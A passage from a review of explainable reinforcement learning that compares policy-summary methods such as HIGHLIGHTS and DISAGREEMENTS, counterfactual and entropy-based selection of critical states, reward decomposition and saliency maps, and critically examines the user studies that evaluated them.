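| Know your Trajectory | Yes, for alternatives | Yes | Yes, ideally from training | Yes | No | None | Each trajectory explained |
| DRL-Monitor | During training | No | No | Yes | Yes | One monitor | During the agent's training |
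| Lazy-MDPs | During training | No | No | No | No | The whole agent | During the agent's training |
| Reward decomposition | During training | No | No | Learned in parts | No | The whole agent | During the agent's training |

For a team that has not yet trained its agent, "the whole agent" in the table overstates the extra work, because the team has to train one anyway. The extra work is only the difference between training an ordinary agent and training one with explanations built in. For reward decomposition, this mostly means learning several values instead of one and making the environment return each type of reward separately. For lazy-MDPs, it can be much more, because the developers have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error. In their Atari experiments, Jacq and colleagues tried six penalties with three training runs each, which amounts to 18 runs for one game.

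A team that already has a good agent can make a HIGHLIGHTS summary from 50 episodes, while switching to an intrinsic method means training and testing a new agent. Trajectory attribution loses much of this advantage because it retrains the agent once for every cluster. A team that has enough computing time for ten retrainings also has enough to train one agent with reward decomposition, provided that its environment or records separate the types of reward.

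How the methods compare also depends on how often the agent changes. A developer who updates an agent every week has to make a new summary or train a new mask each time, and trajectory attribution also requires retraining every comparison agent. An intrinsic method also takes computing time at every update, but it produces its explanation as part of the update, so nobody has to run it separately.

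## Whether selected moments give a true picture of the agent

Five HIGHLIGHTS clips, each 40 states long, show 200 steps of an agent's behaviour. That is a fifth of a 1,000-step game but 0.2% of a 100,000-step one. Viewers have to infer the rest from moments that an algorithm picked because they were unusual, so they can easily reach a wrong conclusion even though every clip is genuine.

### Extreme moments and ordinary behaviour

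Milani and colleagues object that importance scores tend to pick out extreme behaviour, in states where some actions are much worse than the best one. For example, two cars might brake equally well in emergencies while one drifts between lanes on quiet roads. Clips of emergencies would not show the drifting.

They also object that such clips do not help a viewer understand how an agent's behaviours fit together, especially in complex environments, where the clips may be far apart in time. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* examined a Pac-Man agent that hunts a ghost and found that its important states were those where the ghost was already fairly close. These states show how a hunt ends but not how the agent chooses its route to the ghost.

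Milani and colleagues accept that focusing on extremes is useful in high-stakes applications. Someone deciding whether a self-driving car is safe has good reason to start by watching how it handles emergencies, and is misled only if they treat those moments as typical of its driving.

A summary can also include more than one kind of extreme moment. In Sequeira and Gervasio's Frogger study, clips of only low-value and rare moments could make people think all the agents failed equally. But mixing frequent and infrequent states gave a more accurate picture.

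Using a more varied set of clips is a good answer to the complaint that extreme moments are not typical, at least for judging competence. It does not show how behaviours fit together, because the clips are still separate. Topin and Veloso's graphs of how an agent moves between groups of states are better suited to that, but they leave out differences between states in the same group.

### Agents that act alike when it matters

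In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir point out that two good agents may consider the same states important and take the same action in them. Their HIGHLIGHTS summaries would then look alike, however much the agents differ elsewhere. Selected states do sometimes reveal differences. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, the less trained policy's critical states were simpler on average than the other policy's, and at least two of its ten were not really critical. But the method does not guarantee that such differences will appear.

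Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for the differences directly:

1. Run one agent, the Leader, and check at every step what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do in the same state.
2. When they choose different actions, save the state of the simulator and let the Disagreer continue alone for a few steps (5 in Frogger, 10 in a driving task).
3. Restore the saved state, continue with the Leader, and repeat this at every disagreement for 10 episodes.
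4. Score each disagreement by how differently the two agents' paths turn out.
5. Show the five highest-scoring disagreements, leaving out any that overlap too much, with both agents on the screen at once.
6. Swap the roles and start again, because the Leader determines which situations the two agents encounter.

The score in step 4 is

|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|, where V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s).

Here s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach at the end of their separate paths. V_L and V_D are the two agents' estimates of a state's value, rescaled from 0 to 1. Suppose both agents value the Leader's final state at 0.9 and the Disagreer's at 0.3. Adding the two agents' values gives 1.8 for the Leader's state and 0.6 for the Disagreer's, so the disagreement scores 1.2. If the agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place, the disagreement scores zero.

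Amitai and Amir tested the method on 74 people and three Frogger agents. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with limited vision 55,000 and an agent with half the training 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries (p < 0.001 for both pairs that included the expert and p = 0.018 for the other).

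Many people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the expert was indecisive. Amitai and Amir trace this to just one of the five clips, in which the frog jumps back and forth between logs. That clip was apparently enough to hide a twofold difference in score.

The study does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing better moments. The DISAGREEMENTS group saw both agents respond to the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each agent. Showing the agents side by side at random moments might have helped almost as much.

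### Comparing an agent with its updated version

A later experiment, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), includes that comparison. In it, 280 people corrected an agent's moves on a small grid with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the program replaced the agent's policy with whichever available policy best matched the corrections. This did not always improve the agent. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration.

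People who saw the board with the greatest difference were best at choosing the policy that did better on average across 18 boards. They were significantly better than those who saw random boards (p < 0.0001), so the choice of moment matters even when the display is the same. The p-value is probably too small, because the test seems to have treated each person's repeated choices as independent.

The advantage was largest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, people who saw the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure fits the tendency to assume that feedback always helps. The corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When an update did help, people who saw the corrected board were right 89.8% of the time,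 compared with 77.7% for those who saw the greatest difference.

The board with the greatest difference can also mislead. If an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 10 on the remaining one, it is an improvement on average, but the viewer sees only the loss. Finding this board requires a reliable score for both policies, which may not exist if the user's preferences are hard to write down. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining a demonstration on this board with one on the board that the user corrected.

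### Differences in skill and differences in preference

Agents can also disagree because they have different preferences. A car that favors caution may merge behind another car while one that favors speed merges in front, and both may drive well. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) object that DISAGREEMENTS detects differences in ability but disregards differences in preference.

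The scoring formula supports their objection. Suppose each car values its own final position at 0.9 and the other's at 0.5. Each position then totals 1.4, so the disagreement scores zero and the summary will probably leave it out, even though a buyer choosing between the cars would want to see it.

Amitai and Amir tested three highway-driving agents with different aims in a study of 45 people. Participants judged which of two agents had more of a certain trait. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair (p = 0.014), but largely because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent that keeps its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which another agent was rewarded for driving in. On one question about the other pair, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Its clips showed an agent that prefers a clear road driving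 fast in an empty lane, where it looked less careful about distance. Coincidences like these seem to have affected the results as much as the choice of algorithm.

Gajcin and colleagues collect disagreements in the same way but keep one only if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents strongly favour their own choice of action.
- They value the state where they disagree about equally.
- After 10 steps on its own path, each agent is about as satisfied with its position as the other is with its own.

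If one agent ends up much less satisfied, the method treats the disagreement as a difference in ability. Gajcin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into another lane. They compared a cautious policy with four others that gave increasing weight to making progress.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Based on preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
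| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

The counts match how the cars drove. With a weight of 1, the car merged behind the other vehicle, as the cautious one did, and with higher weights it sped up and merged in front. Gajcin and colleagues also compared pairs of policies with the same training and the same preferences. The policies in each pair disagreed between 1,843 and 2,910 times, but the method classed none of the disagreements as preferences. Choosing different actions is therefore weak evidence that two policies have different strategies.

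The method also found no preferences when it compared a trained policy with one given a tenth of the training. This was an easy test, because the undertrained policy had not learned the task at all. A slightly less skilled agent would be harder to classify. The results also depend on thresholds that the user sets.

The explanations are harder to use than clips. Gajcin and colleagues give an example explanation in which one policy prefers smaller values of position, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. They did not test whether people find this helpful.

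### Situations the agent did not meet in training

All of these summaries draw on situations the agents encountered in the environments provided for them. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* that such clips may reveal little about how an agent behaves when conditions change. If every episode starts in the same room, no selection of clips can show what the agent would do in a room it never enters.

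Frost and colleagues therefore use an exploration policy to take the agent somewhere new. They pause the agent at a random point in its training environment, let the exploration policy act for a fixed number of steps, then return control to the agent and record the rest of the episode for the viewer.

If the user does not know what conditions the agent will face, the exploration policy aims to cover all reachable states evenly. A user who expects only small changes can keep the exploration policy close to the states seen in training.

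This works best if the agent will start from a different state that is still reachable in the training environment. It may also work if the rules change in only a few places, because the recordings can show how the agent behaves once a change has pushed it off its usual path. It is unlikely to help if the rules change everywhere, as when every road ices over, or if the new states are unreachable in training.

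Frost and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four connected rooms, with an agent that usually succeeded when it started in its training room and usually failed when it started in another. Thirty people watched ten clips each. Some saw random episodes from the training room, others saw episodes containing the agent's lowest-entropy states, and the rest saw the new recordings. All the participants then saw the agent start in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three continuations was the agent's own.

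| Clips shown | Correct continuation | Correct prediction of success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Exploration recordings | 36% | 69% |

The last column comes from a separate task with 57 people, and its differences are not statistically significant. In the first task, people did significantly better with the exploration recordings than with the alternatives, but guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The result mainly shows how misleading the other clips were. One of the wrong continuations showed an agent that always succeeded in the new room, and people who had seen only successes probably chose it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

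Even people who had watched the agent in the unfamiliar room barely beat guessing. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers could program an exploration policy that covered this simple grid evenly. In a realistic environment, a learned exploration policy might miss the situations that matter. The experiment is good evidence that clips from training can mislead people about new conditions, but weak evidence that the exploration recordings help them understand the agent accurately.

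### When the agent's own values are wrong

Frost and colleagues chose their clips at random and suggest that other researchers could select the most critical ones. But the agent has little experience of the new states shown in these clips, so its action values are least reliable there.

*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (2026) gives an example from inventory management. When the policy that collected the data explored only one corner of the possible inventory states, the learned action values were accurate there but unreliable elsewhere. In another test, the policy covered all the states, but the learned values were still about 0.1 too high.

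HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the worst action's estimated value from the best action's, so errors that differ between actions tend to make unimportant states look important. An error that is the same for every action cancels out. Suppose nine actions are equally good, but the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best and worst estimates will differ by almost 3 on average, when the true gap is zero. The average gap between the best and second-best estimates is only about 0.55, so a measure based on that gap is less vulnerable to these errors.

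Some states score highly because the choice of action matters, and others because the agent badly misjudged one of the actions. A summary makes this problem worse by keeping only the highest-scoring states out of thousands.

Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship between their quick best-minus-worst score and the reward lost to random actions as noisy and weak. (For agents that output action probabilities, the score uses log probabilities instead of action values.) In Beamrider, up to four random actions barely reduced the agent's reward at many of the moments with the highest scores.

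The scores also appeared to be too low for some important moments, even for a Pong agent that averaged more than 20 out of a possible 21 points. An agent only has to rank the best action first to play well, and it can still badly misjudge how much worse the others are. Good performance is therefore not evidence that an agent's importance scores are accurate.

Grushin and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly penalise a method for selecting unimportant moments and tend to ignore the important ones it misses. In a summary, missing an important moment is probably the worse error, because viewers can recognise a pointless clip but can't see one that the algorithm left out.

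### Why both low and high entropy can mark a critical state

Methods that use the agent's action probabilities don't need action values, but researchers disagree about how to interpret the probabilities and use them to measure different things. Huang and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that a state is critical, while *CARL* treats high entropy as the sign.

*CARL*, which trains agents that answer questions by searching the web, defines how critical a state is by

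C(s) = standard deviation of R(τ) over actions a′ drawn from π(·|s),

where R(τ) is the final reward if the agent takes action a′ in state s and then always makes its most likely choice. The score is high if the agent's own alternatives lead to very different results. Across 294 states from 70 tasks, more than half had almost no effect on the reward, and about 10% had a standard deviation above 0.4.

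Measuring this directly takes many reruns, so *CARL* uses entropy as a substitute. Critical states had significantly higher entropy than uncritical ones (p = 0.002), but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The reported effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.42, means a randomly chosen critical state would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71% of the time.

For an agent with two possible actions, the table compares the agent's entropy with Huang and colleagues' value-based score (the best value minus the average) and with *CARL*'s measure.

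| True values of the actions | Chance of taking the first | Entropy (bits) | Best minus average | *CARL*'s measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A car that stops at a red light 99% of the time has learned an important decision. Huang and colleagues would want a passenger to see that decision, but *CARL* would focus on it very little because there is almost nothing left to learn. If the car stopped only half the time, *CARL* would concentrate on that decision, since training can make the better action more likely.

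High entropy can also mean that the choice of action does not matter, for example when both actions have a value of 1. This is the more likely explanation for Huang and colleagues' agents, which received a bonus for randomness, but not for the agents in *CARL*, which receive no such bonus.

*CARL*'s use of entropy seems to work for training. With a reasoning model that could take up to 32 actions, it averaged 59.2 across seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for a standard method, and used 72% fewer actions to update the model. In a separate test with a limit of 10 actions, the score fell from 58.4 to 56.2 when it explored alternatives at random states instead of high-entropy ones.

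High-entropy states would be a risky basis for a safety summary, however. If a car runs a red light 99% of the time, its entropy is as low as that of a car that nearly always stops, so *CARL* would probably leave out this decision. A summary based on Huang and colleagues' entropy definition would include it and show the viewer the wrong choice. But a summary of only low-entropy states could leave out a car that stops half the time, which is also dangerous. Someone checking an agent for safety therefore needs to see both its near-certain choices and its uncertain ones. Rerunning the agent from the uncertain states with different actions would show which of those choices affect the outcome.

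## What people learn from global, local and combined explanations

A summary can contain all the important moments and still teach viewers little. Most of the user studies in the earlier sections compare one method with a simpler alternative, such as HIGHLIGHTS with random clips. A few studies give people different kinds of explanation of the same agents, and these provide the best evidence on whether people learn more from watching what an agent does, from an explanation of why it acts that way, or from both.

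### Two local explanations in one game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition. The researchers built their own strategy game so that every participant would judge the same decisions. On each map, the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gains points for damage to enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies.

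The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, though 78% had spent at least ten hours on games of this kind. There were four groups:

- The control group saw the map, the agent's choice and the score.
- The saliency group also saw five maps of what the agent's values depended on, such as the objects' health.
- The reward group instead saw bars for the points the agent expected from each action, split into six types of reward.
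- The combined group saw both the maps and the bars.

Every participant predicted 14 of the agent's decisions. After each prediction, they saw the agent's choice and their group's explanation of it. At the end, they described in writing how the agent makes decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly on four basic concepts.

The combined group's descriptions scored significantly higher than the control group's (p = 0.005), by about 0.74 standard deviations based on the test statistics. Across all four groups, people who saw reward bars scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). For saliency maps, the difference was about 0.31 standard deviations (p = 0.086).

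Anderson and colleagues conclude that only the combination of saliency maps and reward bars produced a significant improvement over the control group. This does not establish that the saliency maps added anything to the bars, because that would require the combined group to outperform the group that saw only the bars.

Reward bars and saliency maps may have drawn people's attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed a fault in the agent's values had also seen them. During training, the agent had sometimes hit allies while making random moves to explore, and its values still included penalties for these accidents even though the finished agent no longer explored. Ten of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen saliency maps, but half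 of all participants saw these maps, so that split could easily be chance.

The explanations helped much less with prediction. Participants predicted each move before seeing its explanation, so the test measured whether earlier explanations helped in new situations. No group improved over the 14 decisions. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) similarly found that object saliency maps were no better than plain screenshots at helping people predict what a Pac-Man agent would do.

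At three decisions, the combined group predicted worst and the control group best. In one of them, control participants could apply a simple rule, that the agent attacks the enemy with the least health, and it happened to work. Some people in the combined group tried to weigh everything they had seen and predicted wrongly. The combined group also ran out of time on 17 occasions, against 10 for the other three groups together. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) makes the related objection that global explanations are mostly static, and presents an interactive tool called ASQ-IT.

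### Choosing the moments and marking the screen

Anderson and colleagues chose their 14 decisions by hand. Testing a local explanation requires choosing which states to explain, and Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that this choice may affect what people understand. They therefore varied both the choice of states and the local explanation.

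The study used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, another earned reward only for eating power pills, and the last received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it. The 133 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw five short clips of each agent. The clips showed either moments selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random moments, with or without a green saliency overlay. The overlay came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide its output among the input pixels.

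Participants first chose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for suitable objects and losing points for unsuitable ones. They also described the strategy. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which agent in each pair should play for them.

| Clips | Saliency overlay | Average object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
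| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Huber and colleagues measure effects by the rank-biserial correlation r, which is 0 if two groups score alike and 1 if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips improved the object scores over ordinary clips, without the overlay (r = 0.34, p = 0.008) and with it (r = 0.58, p = 0.00003). An r of 0.34 means that a random viewer of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips would outscore a random viewer of ordinary clips about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also helped people choose between agents without the overlay (r = 0.30, p = 0.014), but the improvement with it was not significant (r = 0.13, p = 0.18).

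Saliency maps did not significantly improve results on any measure. The results closest to significance were for choosing between agents with random clips (r = 0.21, p = 0.062) and describing strategies with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (r = 0.20, p = 0.088). The maps may have done harm, since the object score for random clips fell by half when saliency maps were added. Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.04. This is weak evidence because the study made many comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that extra information is harmless.

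Many people seem to have ignored the overlay, as fewer than a third of the written justifications mentioned it. In pilot studies, some people misread it and took an agent's widely spread attention as a sign that the agent was good, when it had not yet learned where to look. Participants with a background in AI chose between agents better with the overlay than without it, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

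The written descriptions suggest that the two explanations convey different information. People who saw saliency maps more often noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Pac-Man, while those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips more often identified what each agent was trying to get.

### Reward bars in place of saliency maps

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues repeated this design with reward bars as the local explanation. They thought bars would be easier to interpret because they show what the agent expects to gain. They placed the bars next to still images because participants in the earlier study had struggled to follow an overlay on moving video. The groups without bars watched video clips.

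The analysis covered 127 people who judged four highway-driving agents and 159 who judged three Pac-Man agents. Participants compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

Reward bars improved the answers in both environments, with p-values of 0.014 to 0.018 on the highway and below 0.001 in Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS clips alone beat random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. Septon and colleagues suspect that the highway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of moments to matter. When people had reward bars, choosing the states with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall in either environment.

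The choice of states may still help people judge an agent whose preferences are similar in strength. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and one Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. The table shows how often people judged these two agents correctly.

| Explanation | Driving agent | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
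| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Reward bars, random states | 44% | 20% |
| Reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS states | 55% | 31% |

When shown with reward bars, HIGHLIGHTS states produced results 11 percentage points higher than random states in each case, but Septon and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. For the Pac-Man agent, adding reward bars to HIGHLIGHTS states improved results by only 1 point.

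### Why the two studies disagree

Huber and colleagues found that the choice of which moments of the agent's behavior to show mattered, and that the local explanation added little. Septon and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The two studies used different local methods, but they also differed in presentation and in the question they asked, so the local method alone may not explain the different results.

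The question participants were asked probably explains much of the difference. Someone who has to say which of two rewards an agent prioritises can almost read the answer off a bar chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. In Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display. In the highway experiment, where the reward settings gave a more independent basis for the correct answers, the statistical evidence that the bars helped was weaker. Neither experiment asked people to use the bars to pick the better agent or predict a move.

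Anderson and colleagues' study offers the best comparison of the two local explanation methods, because it tested both with the same questions in the same game. In that study, the reward bars had only a modest advantage over saliency maps (0.46 against 0.31 standard deviations), which could be due to chance. Reward bars are probably easier for most people to use, but by less than the contrast between the two later studies suggests. The effect of using video instead of still pictures is unknown, because none of these experiments tested the same local explanation in both formats.

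Septon and colleagues also prefer reward bars because they show the agent's real reasoning, while saliency maps may not. The agent does choose by adding up the numbers in the bars. But they trained it with the hybrid reward architecture, and Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the separate values this method learns could be far from the rewards the agent would actually collect, so a viewer who reads a bar as a forecast could be misled.

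### Showing what would change the agent's mind

Reward decomposition can't be used on an agent that has already been trained without it. Huber's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore reports another study, on *counterfactual explanations*, which are altered versions of a screen in which the agent would have chosen a different action. If removing a ghost makes Pac-Man turn around, the viewer can infer that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

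All participants saw still pictures of five HIGHLIGHTS states for each of three Pac-Man agents. Two groups could also move a slider that turned each picture into an altered version. One group's altered pictures came from an existing method, and the other's came from GANterfactual-RL, which Huber and colleagues developed. GANterfactual-RL trains a network to convert screens that lead the agent to one action into screens that lead it to another.

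Participants scored a point for each agent whose most important object they identified. They averaged 0.80 out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Scores with GANterfactual-RL were significantly higher than scores without counterfactuals (r = 0.48, p = 0.001) and scores with the older method (r = 0.28, p = 0.038).

The size of this benefit is uncertain because of how the study excluded people. Each group began with 30 participants, but the control group kept all of them and the GANterfactual-RL group kept only 23. One reason for excluding people was that they never looked at the counterfactuals. This could not apply to the control group, so the remaining participants who saw counterfactuals may have been more diligent than the control group.

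Counterfactuals did not help people choose which agent would score more or survive longer. Huber suggests that this requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent's goals. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will earn more points, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating blue ghosts.

Huber concludes that combined explanations always did at least as well as either part across the three projects. This is true of the average scores on the main tasks, although the combination often only tied with one of its parts. Adding explanations can still make predictions worse. In Anderson and colleagues' study, people who saw two local explanations together sometimes predicted worse than people who saw neither.

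Huber also concludes that developers should prefer intrinsic explanations wherever possible, because people reached 60% of the maximum score with reward decomposition, about half with counterfactuals and 37% with saliency maps. These figures are not comparable because the studies scored answers differently. The saliency study deducted points for wrong objects, the counterfactual study required one particular object, and the reward study offered three answers to each question, so guessing would earn about a third of the points. The figures also cover only one intrinsic method, reward decomposition.

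### Explaining a team of agents

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) tested a global and a local explanation for teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy. A robot may see only the cells next to it, so the order in which the team finishes its tasks can vary from run to run.

The global summary starts from a diagram of one run. Each task appears once, labelled with the robots that did it, and an arrow leads from one task to another if a robot did them in that order. Tasks with no path between them have no known order. For nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had 8 points, while separate graphs for each robot had 534 in total. Study participants saw the contents of the diagrams as a table of which robots do which tasks and a list of ordering rules.

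Twenty people used both this summary and the separate graphs, in random order, to answer questions such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the summary and 3.10 with the graphs (p ≤ 0.01, d = 0.96).

The local explanations are answers to questions about particular tasks. For example, if a user asks when two robots put out a fire, the answer might be that they must first clear the rubble and *may* first need to rescue a victim. The word "may" marks tasks whose order is uncertain. The comparison method applied an explanation technique for single agents to each robot and merged the answers, without marking any uncertainty. Another 21 people used both methods to predict behaviour, and did much better with the new method on "when" questions (d = 2.16), "why not" questions (d = 2.96) and "what next" questions (d =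 2.69).

These effects are very large, but they do not show that local explanations work better than global ones. The two experiments had different participants, questions and comparison methods. The comparison method for the local explanations omitted the uncertain conditions, which may have made some questions very hard to answer. Each person answered only two questions of each type per method. Each d value is the average improvement divided by how much it varied from person to person, so the d values are not on the same scale as the differences between Anderson and colleagues' groups. No participant saw the summary and the local explanations together, so the study does not show whether a team's supervisor would benefit from having both.

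### Satisfaction and understanding

Most of these studies also had people rate the explanations. The ratings often failed to follow what people had learned.

| What changed | Understanding | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues: better moments | Improved | Higher for judging strategy, no clear change for choosing agents |
| Septon and colleagues: reward bars added | Improved | No clear change |
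| Huber: counterfactuals added | Improved with the new method | Lower |
| Boggess and colleagues: new team summary | Improved | Higher on one of seven ratings |
| Boggess and colleagues: answers to questions | Improved | Higher on all seven ratings |

In Huber's study, people without counterfactuals rated their explanations at 3.77 out of 5 for understanding the agents, compared with 3.20 for people who saw the older kind of counterfactual (p = 0.004). Some participants complained about visual flaws in the altered screens, and working out what had changed takes effort. Huber adds that each person saw only one kind of explanation, so people without counterfactuals had nothing to compare theirs with. That cannot be the whole reason, because Boggess and colleagues' participants used both team summaries and still showed little preference for the one that helped them more. A developer who chose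 explanations by asking users which they liked could easily pick the less useful one.

### Whether user studies are the right test

Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers in their 2022 survey. They add that asking whether people *believe* an explanation is useful is not enough. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, repeat both complaints and call for measures of what people can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent or working alongside it. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) uses such a test, asking people to identify which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent learned to pursue. The training reward determines the correct answer, so researchers can use the same question to compare four quite different explanations.

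In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as HIGHLIGHTS and critical states are evaluated only through user studies, which makes results hard to scale up and inconsistent between audiences. They use inductive logic programming to learn logical rules from examples of an agent's behaviour, and they propose measures of these rules that need no participants. Their "activation rate" measures how well the rules match what the agent does, and other measures track how the rules change during training.

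Researchers in the field as a whole test explanations on people too rarely, and they test policy summaries too rarely in other ways. These two complaints are compatible because they concern different papers. In their survey, Milani and colleagues list three papers that summarise behaviour by selecting transitions: Amir and Amir, Huang and colleagues, and Lage and colleagues. All three included user studies, while 37 other papers in the survey did not.

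Veronese and colleagues are right that a user study cannot show how well an explanation would work for a different audience. Most participants here were students or Mechanical Turk workers judging agents in small games. A doctor reviewing a treatment policy would know far more about the task and have much more at stake, and might notice things these participants missed. An engineer might learn more from a saliency map than they did.

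*XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of automatic tests of fidelity and stability, also raises the concern that people favour simple explanations, so relying on their judgement could reward persuasiveness. This is a strong objection to satisfaction ratings but a much weaker one to questions with a correct answer, because people whom an explanation has misled will tend to get them wrong.

Veronese and colleagues' automatic measures apply to logical rules built from predefined features, not to video clips. Even a perfect match between rules and behaviour would not show that anyone had understood the rules. Anderson and colleagues' reward bars showed about 60 people that the agent wrongly predicted penalties for hitting its allies, but only eight of them mentioned it.
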